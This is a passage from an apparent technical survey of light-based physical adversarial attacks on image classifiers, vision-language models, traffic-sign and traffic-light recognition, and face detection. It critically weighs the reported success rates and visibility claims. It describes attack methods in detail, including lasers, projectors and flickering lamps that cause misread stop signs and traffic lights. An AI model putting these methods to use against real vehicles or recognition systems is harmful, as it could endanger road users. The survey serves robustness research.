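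The attacker can get a better trade-off by choosing a different measure of visible change. The results in the table come from minimising plain pixel differences. When Huang and Ling minimised ΔE instead, targeted success at a measured ΔE of 2.70 rose from 61.3% to 73.8%. With a fainter pattern, at a ΔE of 2.33, success fell to 45.6%.

A better model of the scene also helps. Huang and Ling compared SPAA with a two-step method that computes a digital attack and then works out what to project. At a ΔE of about 2.76, the two-step method reached the target label in 31.5% of attempts, roughly half SPAA's rate at a similar visibility. In one scene, its attack needed a pattern inside a bucket's shadow, where the projector's light could not reach.

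They also tested a single coloured square, an enlarged version of the one-pixel attack in *Projecting Trouble*. It never produced the target label, and it caused an error in only 6 of 39 untargeted attempts. Its average ΔE was about 2.4, so a visible change alone was usually not enough to mislead these classifiers.

### CAPAA: one pattern for several classifiers

SPAA fits each pattern to one classifier and one camera position. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) kept PCNet and the alternating steps but summed the adversarial part of the objective over the three classifiers that Huang and Ling had attacked. It also concentrated the pattern on the regions that most influence the classifiers' decisions. These usually lie on the object, whereas a pattern on the background can drop out of view when the camera moves.

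The tests covered ten objects with seven camera settings: the original position, 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of focal length. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks, averaged over all seven settings and three classifiers.

| Minimum ΔE (setting) | SPAA: measured ΔE | SPAA: success | CAPAA: measured ΔE | CAPAA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 51.4% | 2.10 | 74.8% |
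| 3 | 3.01 | 62.9% | 2.82 | 81.9% |
| 4 | 3.83 | 68.7% | 3.46 | 84.8% |
| 5 | 4.63 | 75.7% | 3.83 | 86.7% |

Fainter patterns again succeed less often. Untargeted SPAA attacks succeeded almost every time with a fixed camera and a known classifier, but now fail a quarter to half of the time.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much better CAPAA copes with a moving camera. Ten objects, seven settings and three classifiers make 210 trials, but SPAA's rate of 68.73% cannot come from 210 trials, though it does equal 433 out of 630. This suggests that Li and colleagues tested each SPAA pattern on all three classifiers, including the two it was not designed for. Much of CAPAA's lead would then come from designing each pattern for several classifiers at once. Concentrating the pattern on important regions left the average success rate at 82.0% but made the patterns less visible, lowering ΔE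 from 4.66 to 3.83 at the highest setting.

CAPAA's lead over SPAA nearly disappears on classifiers that were not used in the optimisation. Against four such networks, all newer than the original three, CAPAA's success rates ranged from 29.3% for Swin Transformer (2021) to 58.2% for MobileNetV3 (2019), and SPAA's were only 2 to 4 points lower. An attacker who does not know the target model therefore gains little from optimising against three older models together.

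### VIPA: one pattern for many viewpoints

PCNet predicts the photograph from only one camera position, so CAPAA computes its pattern for a single view, although Li and colleagues tested it from several. *VIPA* replaces PCNet with a three-dimensional model of the scene. It builds on *GS-ProCams* (2024), a simulator that represents surfaces as many small, soft-edged discs called Gaussians. Each disc has a position, tilt, size and opacity, and a colour and roughness that determine how it reflects light.

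The computer fits these discs to photographs taken from 18 viewpoints under several projected pictures, and can then predict how a new pattern would look from each viewpoint. The objective averages the error over the 18 views and sums it over three classifiers. The alternating steps are the same as before. This method resembles expectation over transformation, but it uses a fixed set of views of a real scene instead of random simulated ones.

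The researchers tested five scenes from 20 viewpoints not used for training. The classifiers were Inception v3 and two newer networks, the transformer ViT (2021) and ConvNeXt V2 (2023). VIPA's average success rate for untargeted attacks was 74.9%, compared with 58.3% for SPAA and 56.9% for CAPAA. For targeted attacks, the rates were 32.0% for VIPA, 7.2% for SPAA and 18.8% for CAPAA.

VIPA succeeded in 71.3% of untargeted trials and SPAA in 57.7%, even though SPAA had a separate pattern for each classifier. Both methods had the same measured ΔE of 1.58, so VIPA's advantage does not come from a more visible pattern. CAPAA did no better than SPAA in the untargeted test, which supports the view that CAPAA's earlier lead came mostly from handling several classifiers.

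Raising the minimum visible change barely affected VIPA's measured ΔE, so these results do not show how its success depends on faintness. A second experiment, on three new scenes, compared patterns computed for different numbers of viewpoints. With one viewpoint, untargeted success was 50.7% and ΔE was about 1.45. With nine viewpoints the figures were 79.3% and 1.56, and with 18 they were 90.9% and 1.62. Patterns that work from more directions were thus slightly more visible, but the increase was small relative to the gain in success rate.

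The scene matters nearly as much. With 18 viewpoints, untargeted success was 90.9% in the second experiment but 74.9% in the first, where it ranged from 63.3% for a can of hair spray to 91.1% for a jersey. Some targeted attacks, such as getting a teddy bear classified as sunscreen, failed with every method. The researchers attribute this to how little the two categories have in common.

### Movement, daylight and unfamiliar cameras

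None of the four studies tested a moving object. VIPA needs the object to stay still from the first photograph to the final projection, which takes roughly an hour including computing time. Even a slight shift can misalign the pattern and force the researchers to start again. Dark surfaces, such as the deep brown areas of a basketball, and complicated shapes, such as a plant with dense leaves, lead to poor scene models.

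Outdoor evidence is almost as scarce. Gnanasambandam and colleagues made a classifier label a stop sign as a 30 speed limit sign in one outdoor scene, but did not report how bright the scene was. Huang and Ling name sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of SPAA. Each scene model describes the lighting at calibration, so a passing cloud could make it inaccurate. SLAP's loss of contrast in brighter light also suggests that faint patterns would be among the first to stop working.

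The attacker also had an advantage in these experiments because the researchers calibrated the pattern with the same camera that later supplied the classifier's pictures. A real attacker would usually have to calibrate with a different camera from the one in the target car or building, and the two could differ in lens, exposure and colour processing. SLAP's patterns still worked when the camera was changed from a webcam to a phone, but they were far more conspicuous than those of SPAA or VIPA.

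The range of models is also narrow, since all four studies attacked classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. It is still an open question whether faint projected patterns can mislead a model that describes a whole scene in words.

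## Laser beams, spots and coloured lamps

An attacker using a laser pointer can vary only a few properties of the light, such as its colour, width, angle, position and brightness, and cannot project a detailed picture. Since 2021, researchers have built attacks that search these settings for a combination that misleads a network. These attacks need much less preparation than a calibrated projector pattern, but a single beam with so few settings rarely works from many viewpoints.

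### Searching over a few numbers

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains about 150,000 numbers. A white-box attacker can calculate how to change all of them at once. A black-box attacker who sees only the model's confidence has to change the input, run the model again and check whether the confidence fell. This is practical when the attacker has only five numbers to adjust, but very slow with 150,000.

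In 2021, Duan, Mao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, introduced AdvLB, which describes a laser beam by five numbers and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; f_y\big(\mathrm{clip}(x+l_\theta)\big), \qquad \theta=(\lambda, r, b, w, \alpha)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $l_\theta$ is the simulated beam and $f_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label $y$. The beam is a straight line with colour $\lambda$, angle $r$, position $b$, width $w$ and intensity $\alpha$. Clipping keeps each pixel within the range an image can store. The simulation only adds light, as a real lamp does.

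The search starts from a random beam, changes one setting by a random step and keeps the change if the network's confidence in the correct label falls. It stops when the label changes. It can get stuck at a beam that no small change improves, so the program repeats it from new random starts. AdvLB succeeded on 72.8% of images with one start and 95.1% with 200. It needed 834 queries on average. The test used an untargeted attack on ResNet-50 (2015) and 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

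Beams that were not tuned to each picture also caused errors. A yellow beam in a fixed position had a 58.9% success rate over 1,000 photographs, and a violet beam one pixel wide had a 30.8% success rate. The researchers do not say whether they excluded photographs the network already got wrong for these tests. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 22% of unaltered test images, so the thin beam may have caused few of the errors.

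Duan and colleagues found two kinds of error. In the first, the beam's colour combined with the object's texture to resemble something else. For example, a hedgehog under violet light was classified as a cardoon, a thistle-like plant. In the second, the network seemed to respond to the beam itself. Adding yellow, orange or red beams raised the share of images with "candle" among the top five labels from 0.19% to 6.21%.

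### Laser spots and flat colour

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, replaced the beam with a group of small round spots. Their attack, AdvLS, adjusts only the position and colour of each spot, using a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines them, makes random changes and discards the worst. AdvLS needed only 143 to 241 queries on average, depending on the colour, but it succeeded less often than AdvLB in simulation.

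*Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, Shi and Tian, 2022) proposes AdvCP, which uses a projector as a coloured lamp. It casts one flat colour over a polygon and searches over the polygon's corners, the colour and the intensity. The search moves a swarm of candidate settings, drawing each towards its own best result and the swarm's best. AdvCP also applies expectation over transformation to brightness, position and colour.

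All three attacks were untargeted and aimed at ResNet-50:

| Attack | Simulated, 1,000 images | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLB | 95.1% | 100% (three objects, number of trials not given) | 77.43% (number of trials not given) |
| AdvLS | 75.8% to 87.7%, by colour | 100% of 25 | 66.7% of 108 |
| AdvCP | 97.60% | 100% of 74 | 82.14% of 112 |

The indoor tests used easy conditions. Duan and colleagues placed a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background to exclude other influences. AdvCP was tested indoors on objects that included a broom, a jersey and a street sign.

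The AdvLS study reports outdoor success rates of 80.56% from straight ahead, 77.78% at 30 degrees and 41.67% at 45 degrees. These correspond to 29, 28 and 15 successes out of 36 photographs each, which together give the overall rate in the table. The study calls AdvLS significantly more robust than AdvLB because 80.56% is higher than AdvLB's outdoor rate. But with only 36 photographs, the true straight-ahead rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, so the comparison does not show which attack is more robust.

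Of the 29 head-on photographs that fooled ResNet-50, AlexNet (2012) and DenseNet (2017) each misread all 29, VGG-19 (2014) misread 6 and Inception v3 (2015) misread 3. The study does not report whether these networks could read the sign without the spots, so some of these misreadings may be ordinary errors unrelated to the spots. Duan and colleagues warn of the same problem with any untargeted attack outdoors.

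AdvCP succeeds more often as its projected colour becomes more intense, and so more visible. In simulation, it succeeded on 24.6% of images at an intensity of 0.1, 61.9% at 0.3, 85.1% at 0.5 and 97.5% at 0.8. The headline rate therefore depends on a strong colour. Hu and colleagues argue that people would mistake the projection for stray coloured light in a city street, but they report no test with observers.

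### Claims of daytime success

Hu and colleagues call AdvLS the first light-based physical attack to work in the daytime. They cite their outdoor photographs as support but do not report the light level. Daylight varies greatly. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of altered road signs, reports about 7,000 lux for its cloudy test, less than half the light of a sunny day.

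The claim is plausible because a laser concentrates its light. One lumen on one square centimetre is 10,000 lux. On a surface that already receives 7,000 lux, that spot would have a contrast ratio of 2.4, about the same as SLAP's projector achieved in a bright room. Spread over a stop sign of 0.3 square metres, the same lumen would add only about 3 lux. A laser can therefore be visible in daylight on a tiny part of the sign, but that part covers only a few pixels when the camera is far away.

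AdvCP lacks this advantage because its outdoor version covers the whole sign with colour. The study gives no light level for its 82.14% result either, and its conclusion describes a threat to vision systems "in low-light environments". Duan and colleagues likewise present AdvLB as a tool for studying poor lighting.

An attack can also use sunlight as its light source. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a mirror to reflect coloured shapes of sunlight onto objects because, they argued, earlier optical attacks such as AdvLB worked only in the dark. The reflected light gets brighter as the sun does, so its contrast does not fade towards noon. A flat mirror can at most roughly double the light on a surface in full sun, but it has a much stronger effect on a surface in shade.

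### A beam that changes with the scene

Expectation over transformation makes printed patches more robust, but *Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2024) argues that it does little for lasers. A patch has thousands of points to adjust, so the optimisation can include features that work at different distances and angles. With a beam, only the slope, width and colour can be adjusted. If a thin red line works from far away and a wide green one works from nearby, there may be no single beam that works from both.

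Their attack, Embodied Laser Attack (ELA), changes the beam as the car approaches:

1. A fixed roadside camera films the car.
2. A small neural network uses the car's position in that picture to estimate where the sign appears in the car's own camera, and how distorted it looks.
3. A second network, the agent, chooses the beam's slope, width and colour for that view, starting from the settings used for the previous frame.

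The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. They rewarded it for fooling three stand-in classifiers quickly and for keeping the beam narrow. During an attack, the agent gets no feedback from the car's classifier.

Sun and colleagues tested ELA mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, using four road signs and 100 test frames per sign. Against Inception v3, one of the classifiers used to train the agent, ELA succeeded in 33% to 76% of frames, depending on the sign, compared with 1% to 15% for AdvLB and 0% to 17% for AdvLS. Sun and colleagues confined the light from all three attacks to the sign. In AdvLB's original simulation, the beam could cross the whole picture, so changes to the background may explain some of its 95.1% success rate.

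A second experiment tested the argument about expectation over transformation more directly. The researchers used that method to optimise a single fixed laser beam, then compared it with ELA on three classifiers that neither attack had trained on. On average across all combinations of sign and classifier, the fixed beam succeeded in 19% of frames and ELA in 50%. This supports the argument, although the researchers optimised the fixed beam on only a tenth of the training data. ELA still fooled DenseNet-121 on the stop sign in only 16% of frames.

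In the "physical" test, one person held a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera, and the researchers later added a simulated laser beam to the videos. ELA succeeded in 44% to 68% of frames, with the highest rate at night. These results show that the agent can cope with real camera movement, but not whether a real beam would be bright enough.

Adapting the beam also takes time and equipment. ELA took 0.13 to 0.22 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 2 to 3 metres. The attacker needs a camera, a computer and a steerable laser at the roadside, which are easier to discover than a handheld pointer.

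### Lasers on traffic-light reflectors

In older traffic lights, a mirror behind each incandescent bulb directs the bulb's light out through a coloured lens. In 2024, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues showed in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* that a laser shone in through the lens hits this mirror and scatters, making the lens glow as if the bulb were on. The narrow beam becomes a large bright disc, which looks to a camera like a genuine signal.

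The lens limits the choice of colour, because a red lens blocks green light and a green lens blocks red. Near-infrared light passes through all the lenses and looks magenta to a camera without an infrared filter. Yan and colleagues aimed a laser at the camera and had to follow the car, but here the target does not move, so the attacker has nothing to follow.

The researchers tested the classifiers from the open driving platforms Apollo and Autoware, and an Inception v3 network that they trained on US traffic lights. In a room with 50 lux of ambient light and the traffic light switched off, all three classified green laser light in the green lens as a green signal, and red laser light in the red lens as some form of red or stop signal.

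The results were less uniform when the traffic light was on:

- **Apollo** read a red signal as green under a green laser, and a green signal as red under a red laser.
- **Autoware** read both signals as a red signal for turning right. It never turned red into green, the most dangerous error.
- **The US-trained network** read green as stop under a red laser but still recognised a red signal under a green one. Infrared light did make it read red as green.

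These results come from the study's tables, which contradict a statement in its text that green laser light turned red into green for all three classifiers.

In a further indoor test, at 110 lux, a camera moved from 20 metres to 5 metres from the traffic light at 2.6 kilometres per hour. Under an infrared laser, the US-trained network read red as green in 86% of frames and green as red in 100%. The study does not report how many runs the test included. In an indoor test with a stationary camera, the laser also worked up to 25 metres from the traffic light. Bhupathiraju and colleagues left outdoor tests to future work and expect the laser would need to be stronger in proportion to the ambient light.

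The study covers only incandescent traffic lights. Newer ones use arrays of LEDs, which may scatter a laser differently. The real bulb also stays on during the attack, so the camera captures two lit signals at once. Software could check for this unusual combination.

### A triangle of light and vision-language models

Recent lighting attacks target more than classifiers with fixed labels. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) describes a black-box attack that varies indoor lighting to mislead agents that navigate by written directions, and *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) applies a similar search to spotlights on robot workspaces. In April 2026, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* introduced MSLA, an attack on models that process images and text together.

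MSLA places one coloured triangle of light in the scene. Nine numbers describe it: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the corners. A genetic algorithm searches for a triangle that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and spreads the remaining confidence over many wrong ones.

The researchers first attacked four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches each of several written labels. They used 300 photographs and 80 possible labels. Accuracy fell least for EVA-CLIP, from 98% to 36%. It fell from 97% to 29% for OpenCLIP, from 98% to 23% for MetaCLIP and from 93% to 11% for OpenAI's CLIP.

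They then gave the altered pictures to six models that write captions and answer questions. These models use CLIP-type networks to process images, so the attacker had tuned the light against a similar component. GPT-4 scored the captions for consistency and the answers for correctness, both out of 100:

| Model | Captions: before | Captions: after | Answers: before | Answers: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
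| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 56.2 | 68 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 56.3 | 64 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 41.7 | 45 | 3 |
| BLIP-2 (3.4 billion parameters) | 75.1 | 53.9 | 63 | 6 |
| BLIP-2 (4.1 billion parameters) | 75.0 | 49.9 | 54 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 59.4 | 68 | 15 |

Performance dropped more on question answering than on captioning, probably because a correct answer often depends on one detail, while a caption can be partly right. In one case, a model's count of bears rose from 3 to "about 100".

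LLaVA-1.6 lost the fewest points in captioning, and the researchers suggest that larger models may be more robust, but the table gives little support for this. LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion parameters, the same as LLaVA-1.6, but lost more points than InstructBLIP, which has 4.1 billion. The two LLaVA models also ended with almost identical caption scores, so LLaVA-1.6 lost less mainly because it started lower. All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

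The simulated triangle covers the picture at 50% opacity. If the program blends colours in the usual way, the triangle also halves the brightness of whatever lies underneath, which a real lamp cannot do. The attack had little success below 30% opacity.

In the physical test, the researchers shone the triangle onto everyday objects with a torch and filmed each for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. OpenAI's CLIP was the most robust, although it had been the weakest of the four in simulation, while EVA-CLIP was among the most affected. This suggests that the simulation is a poor guide to how the models compare under real light. For captioning and question answering, the study reports only individual examples, such as a model that mistook a backpack for a vase. It does not give the light level for any physical test.

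## Flicker too fast for the eye

Anyone near the target can see a laser spot or a projected triangle, but a lamp that flickers very quickly looks like a steady light. A camera with a rolling shutter records the flicker as stripes. Sayles and colleagues used such a lamp to make a classifier label a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of photographs, and Guo and colleagues later made another classifier misread a stop sign filmed from a moving car. Both attacks need the camera to use a short exposure time, which depends largely on how bright the scene is.

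### Why people see a steady light

The eye, like a camera, adds up light over a short time. People can see slow flicker, but flashes merge when they come fast enough. The critical flicker fusion frequency is the lowest frequency at which a flickering light looks completely steady to an average observer, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz).

This frequency rises by about the same number of hertz with each tenfold increase in the light reaching the retina (the Ferry–Porter law). Enlarging the flickering patch has a similar effect (the Granit–Harper law). In *Peripheral Flicker Fusion at High Luminance*, Fernandez-Alonso, Innes and Read (2023) explain both laws and report tests on five people who saw very bright green light from the corner of the eye. As the light got brighter, the frequency levelled off at about 90 Hz for a patch 5.7 degrees wide and about 100 Hz for one 10 degrees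 wide. An evenly lit surface that flickers at several hundred hertz should therefore look steady however bright it is.

A light that flickers too fast for the eye to notice looks as bright as a steady light with the same average output. This is the Talbot–Plateau law. A lamp that is on 1% of the time looks about 1% as bright as the same lamp left on. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, used this to hide a pulsed laser aimed at a camera. Longer pulses fooled the classifier more often but also made the laser visible from more directions.

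### When fast flicker becomes visible again

The usual estimate that flicker becomes invisible at 50 to 90 Hz comes mostly from experiments with evenly lit patches. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, also tested a patch with a sharp edge, whose bright and dark halves kept swapping places. Their ten viewers saw the even patch as steady above about 65 Hz. All of them saw flicker at more than 200 Hz when the patch had an edge, and for the median viewer it disappeared only above 500 Hz. Blurring the edge weakened the effect, and enough ambient light hid it.

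That result casts doubt on an earlier attack on face recognition. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes how Shen and colleagues projected a pattern onto a face, alternating it with a second picture that cancels it out, so that viewers should see only a plain colour. Fang, Jiang and colleagues write in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) that the attack assumes people cannot separate the two pictures if they change more than 25 times a second. Davis and colleagues also alternated a picture with its inverse, and people saw the flicker at far higher rates. A faint pattern in a bright room would be harder to see than their sharp, high-contrast edge, but 25 changes a second is a weak basis for calling the pattern invisible.

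Eye movements can reveal even faster flicker. When the eyes jump from one point to another, the image of a lamp sweeps across the retina and each flash lands in a different place. The viewer briefly sees a row of separate lamps, called a phantom array. Martinsons, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *The Phantom Array Effect Explained Using Simple Formulas*, show that the copies are $\omega/f$ degrees apart, where $\omega$ is the speed of the eye movement in degrees per second and $f$ is the flicker frequency. If the lamp itself is $l$ degrees wide, the copies overlap and the effect disappears above

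$$f_{high} = \frac{\omega}{l}$$

The limit is 3,000 Hz for an eye moving at 300 degrees per second and a lamp 0.1 degrees wide (about 2 centimetres at 10 metres). Martinsons and colleagues expect people to be most sensitive at about 400 to 1,000 Hz and to see the effect much more easily in dark surroundings.

An attack lamp can therefore look steady to someone who stares at it but visibly flicker for someone who glances past. Miller, Irvin and colleagues (2024) report in *Visibility and annoyance of the phantom array effect varies with age* that the effect also occurs with mirror-like reflections of a lamp, and that its visibility varies with age and a history of migraine. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* notes that contours lit by the lamp can produce it too. The white letters of a stop sign have such contours, though they contrast less with their background than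 a bare lamp does at night.

The Talbot–Plateau law also has exceptions. Greene and Morrison (2026), in *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law*, showed people letters flickering at 250 Hz with the same average brightness as the background. Under the law, the letters should have been invisible. People still recognised about 85% of solid letters when each flash lasted 2 microseconds, and about 40% when each lasted 2,000. An attacker who packs the light into extremely short, bright flashes could therefore make the light easier to notice.

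A more basic problem is that the whole pattern repeats slowly. The lamp used by Sayles and colleagues could change every 120 microseconds, but its full sequence lasted as long as the camera took to capture an image, about 31 milliseconds. The sequence repeated about 32 times a second, well below the fusion frequency, so people could see it flicker if one half contained much more light than the other. In one version of their attack, Guo and colleagues filled the gaps between sequences to avoid visible flicker at the camera's frame rate.

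Sayles and colleagues treat their light as invisible by design and report no test with observers. Guo and colleagues leave such a test to future work. The claim that people cannot see these attacks is therefore based on general flicker-fusion thresholds, which do not account for edges, eye movements or slowly repeating patterns.

### How the camera records stripes

The lamp and the camera normally run out of step, so Sayles and colleagues add one term to their formula for the striped image:

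$$I(x,y) = I_{amb}(x,y) + I_{sig}(x,y)\,g(y+\delta)$$

As before, $g$ is the lamp's average brightness during one row's exposure. The new term, $\delta$, is the timing offset between lamp and camera, counted in rows. The attacker usually doesn't know when a frame begins. If rows start 30 microseconds apart and the frame begins 3 milliseconds later than expected, the whole pattern shifts by 100 rows.

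The camera blurs the flicker over a number of rows equal to the exposure time divided by the delay between rows. With a delay of 30 microseconds, that is about 44 rows for an exposure of 1/750 of a second and about 556 for 1/60 of a second. Because neighbouring rows share nearly all of their exposure, the change from the darkest possible stripe to the brightest takes at least that many rows. At 1/60 of a second, it would take up about half the height of a 1,088-row image.

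Suppose the lamp flickers at 1,000 Hz and is on for half of each cycle. With an exposure of 1/4000 of a second, some rows record only the dark part of the cycle and others only the bright part, so $g$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1/750 of a second, it ranges from about 0.38 to 0.63. At 1/60 of a second, every row averages over more than 16 cycles, and $g$ stays between 0.49 and 0.51. The stripes nearly disappear, and the camera records almost the same steady light that the eye sees.

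Lamps that run on mains electricity also leave dark bands in short exposures. *BurstDeflicker* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these bands can interfere with object detection and tracking. Stripes in a recording therefore do not prove an attack, and an attacker's pattern may have to work in images that already contain bands from the room lights.

### The coffee mug experiment

Sayles and colleagues presented their attack at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2021. They targeted ResNet-101 (2015), a classifier whose internals they could use. Their program searched for a lamp signal $f$ that solves

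$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{C,T,\delta}\big[J(M(C(I)),k)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the classifier, $k$ is the target label and $J$ is a penalty that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that label. The program averages over colour errors $C$, changes of viewpoint and lighting $T$, and timing offsets $\delta$. This is expectation over transformation with timing as an extra unknown, since the stripes must fool the classifier wherever they land in the picture.

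The attacker has little control over the pattern, because each stripe crosses the whole lit object, has a single colour and lets the object's own texture show through. The researchers found that they could not pick target labels at random. Instead, they first ran a short untargeted attack to find the labels that stripes produced most easily, then chose among those, leaving out labels too close to the correct one.

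Success rates in simulation varied widely, even for these favourable targets. The attack caused a coffee mug to be classified as perfume in 99% of cases and a teddy bear as a tennis ball in 92%, but a rifle as binoculars in only 35%. Each figure is an average over 200 simulated views and all timing offsets.

For the physical test, the researchers lit a real mug with coloured LEDs and photographed it with a 2016 phone. ResNet-101 recognised the mug in every comparison photograph taken without the attack. Under the attack, it classified the mug as "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different positions at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. At 1/750 of a second, with a signal computed for that exposure, it did so in 72% of 194 photographs. In a separate test of exposure times, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time at 1/750 of a second or shorter and stopped working at exposures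 longer than 1/250 of a second.

The lamps were also strong enough that people would see a brightly lit mug, even though they might not see the stripes. In simulation, the researchers set the average pixel value to 85 out of 255 without the lamps and 160 with them fully on, to match their physical set-up. After the standard correction for the nonlinear relationship between pixel values and light, these figures imply that the lamps supplied roughly three times as much light as the surroundings, a contrast ratio of about 4. SLAP's projector had a similar ratio at 300 lux.

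The researchers could not find one signal that worked across widely different levels of ambient light, so they computed a separate signal for each level. An attacker could measure the light and switch to the matching signal. A printed sticker needs no such adjustment, but it cannot change its target label on demand.

### Lamps that supply most of the light

An attacker who controls the main lamp in a room can make parts of the picture truly dark, which an added projector cannot do. If the room has little other light, the rows the camera exposes while the lamp is off come out almost black. Fang and colleagues used this against face recognition, flickering an ordinary LED lamp at 500 to 1,000 Hz to put wide dark stripes across the face in the image.

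Their stripes hid the faces of three volunteers from the detectors MTCNN (2016) and RetinaFace (2019) in every photograph, and from the older Dlib detector in about 93% to 98% of them, depending on the flicker rate. All three detectors had found every face under normal light. A second attack used narrower stripes to make face-verification systems match two different people, with a reported success rate of 100%. It assumes the attacker also controls the lamp when the legitimate user's face is first recorded, so both pictures have stripes.

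The test conditions strongly favoured the attack, with the exposure fixed at 1/4000 of a second and the camera only 18 to 28 centimetres from the face. The researchers assumed that nobody can see flicker above 200 Hz, but the 500 to 1,000 Hz range they used largely overlaps with the frequencies at which the phantom array is easiest to see. Their lamp was probably too wide to produce a clear array at close range, but a small reflection of it, such as one in a pair of glasses, might.

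### GhostStripe: stripes on a moving sign

GhostStripe, the attack by Guo and colleagues, aims to keep the same wrong label for as long as the sign is in view. Two effects work against this:

- **The stripes drift.** If the lamp's sequence repeats 0.3 milliseconds too early in each frame, and rows start 30 microseconds apart, the stripes move by 10 rows per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is 300 rows every second.
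- **The sign moves and grows in the picture.** The classifier receives only the part of the image that contains the sign, so even stationary stripes would fall on different parts of the sign as the car approaches.

GhostStripe stops the drift by matching the lamp's repetition rate to the camera's frame rate. A roadside sensor tracks the car, and the system uses the car's position to estimate the sign's position and size in the camera's image. It then shifts and stretches the light sequence to fit.

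In the untargeted version, the attacker still does not know when each frame starts. The stripes stay in place relative to the sign, but the attacker cannot choose where they fall, so the wrong label is unpredictable. In the targeted version, a sensor attached to the camera's power cable supplies the frame timing, which lets the attacker choose the label. Installing the sensor requires physical access to the car beforehand.

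The researchers tested both versions on a real road, in daytime under partly cloudy skies, with a car moving at about 10 kilometres per hour. They used the default main camera in the reference design for Baidu's Apollo. A small classifier, based on the AlexNet (2012) design and trained on German traffic signs, classified a stop sign in the video. Without an attack, it had recognised the researchers' signs in every frame. The table gives average shares of frames.

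| Method | Any wrong label | Most common wrong label, or the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Earlier method of Sayles and colleagues, without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, untargeted, white-box | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe, untargeted, black-box | 73.4% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe, targeted, white-box | at least 89.5% in each run | 83.2% |
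| GhostStripe, targeted, black-box | at least 89.5% in each run | 82.4% |
| Targeted, without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |

In its best run, the untargeted version kept the same wrong label in more than 94% of frames. The targeted version reached more than 97%. These figures are the ones usually quoted, but an average untargeted run kept one wrong label in only about half of the frames. Random stripes failed, so added flicker alone was not enough. The last row of the table shows how much the attack gained from following the car.

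Success also depended on the sign. In a test with a stationary camera, the white-box attack could get a stop sign misclassified as any of six conflicting signs in at least 70% of frames. The triangular "yield" sign had only one workable target, and the black-box attack reached that target in 10.1% of frames. Horizontal stripes can change a sign's colours but not its outline, a constraint that had also limited SLAP against Mask R-CNN.

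The targeted attack succeeded more often as the car approached the sign. When the sign first came into view, 46.7% of frames had the target label, compared with more than 80% within 25 metres. The results did not differ noticeably between 20 and 30 kilometres per hour.

Distance matters partly because a distant sign covers fewer rows. Based on the camera's dimensions, a sign 75 centimetres high would cover about 300 rows at 10 metres but only 94 at 32 metres. At an exposure of 1/750 of a second, the 44-row blur covers about half of the distant sign. At 1/250 of a second, the blur is about 133 rows, more than the whole sign. In a scale model of the road, the targeted attack worked over the full range of distances at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, up to the equivalent of 17.5 metres at 1/500, and never at 1/250.

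Sayles and colleagues found nearly the same limit with a different camera, probably because the two sensors have similar readout speeds. Both take roughly 30 milliseconds to start all their rows, so an exposure of 1/250 of a second blurs the stripes over about an eighth of the picture's height. A sensor that starts its rows faster would blur them over more of the height.

The experiment did not include a car that acted on the labels. Guo and colleagues found no public driving software that responds to traffic signs read by a camera, so it is unknown how a vehicle would react to a label that is wrong in 80% of frames and either correct or wrong in a different way in the rest.

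### Bright scenes and dim scenes

Bright surroundings make the stripes sharper but fainter against the ambient light, and dim surroundings have the opposite effect. For a rough estimate of how these effects combine, suppose a lamp adds 1,000 lux for one millisecond in each frame, rows start 30 microseconds apart, and the camera keeps the product of exposure time and ambient light at 5 lux-seconds. The webcam in SLAP's calibration came close to this, with 4.0 lux-seconds at 120 lux and 5.4 at 600 lux.

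| Ambient light (lux) | Exposure time | Rows the flash reaches | Extra light in the brightest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 ms | 200 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 2 ms | 100 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 1 ms | 67 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 0.25 ms | 42 | 5% |

As ambient light rises to 5,000 lux, the stripe gets narrower without losing contrast. Doubling the ambient light halves the lamp's relative strength, but it halves the exposure time too, so the flash fills twice as much of the exposure. Above 5,000 lux, the flash already fills the whole exposure of the brightest rows, and more ambient light only weakens the stripe. A stronger lamp would improve the contrast at every light level, but it would not sharpen the broad stripes in dim light unless it also made the camera shorten its exposure.

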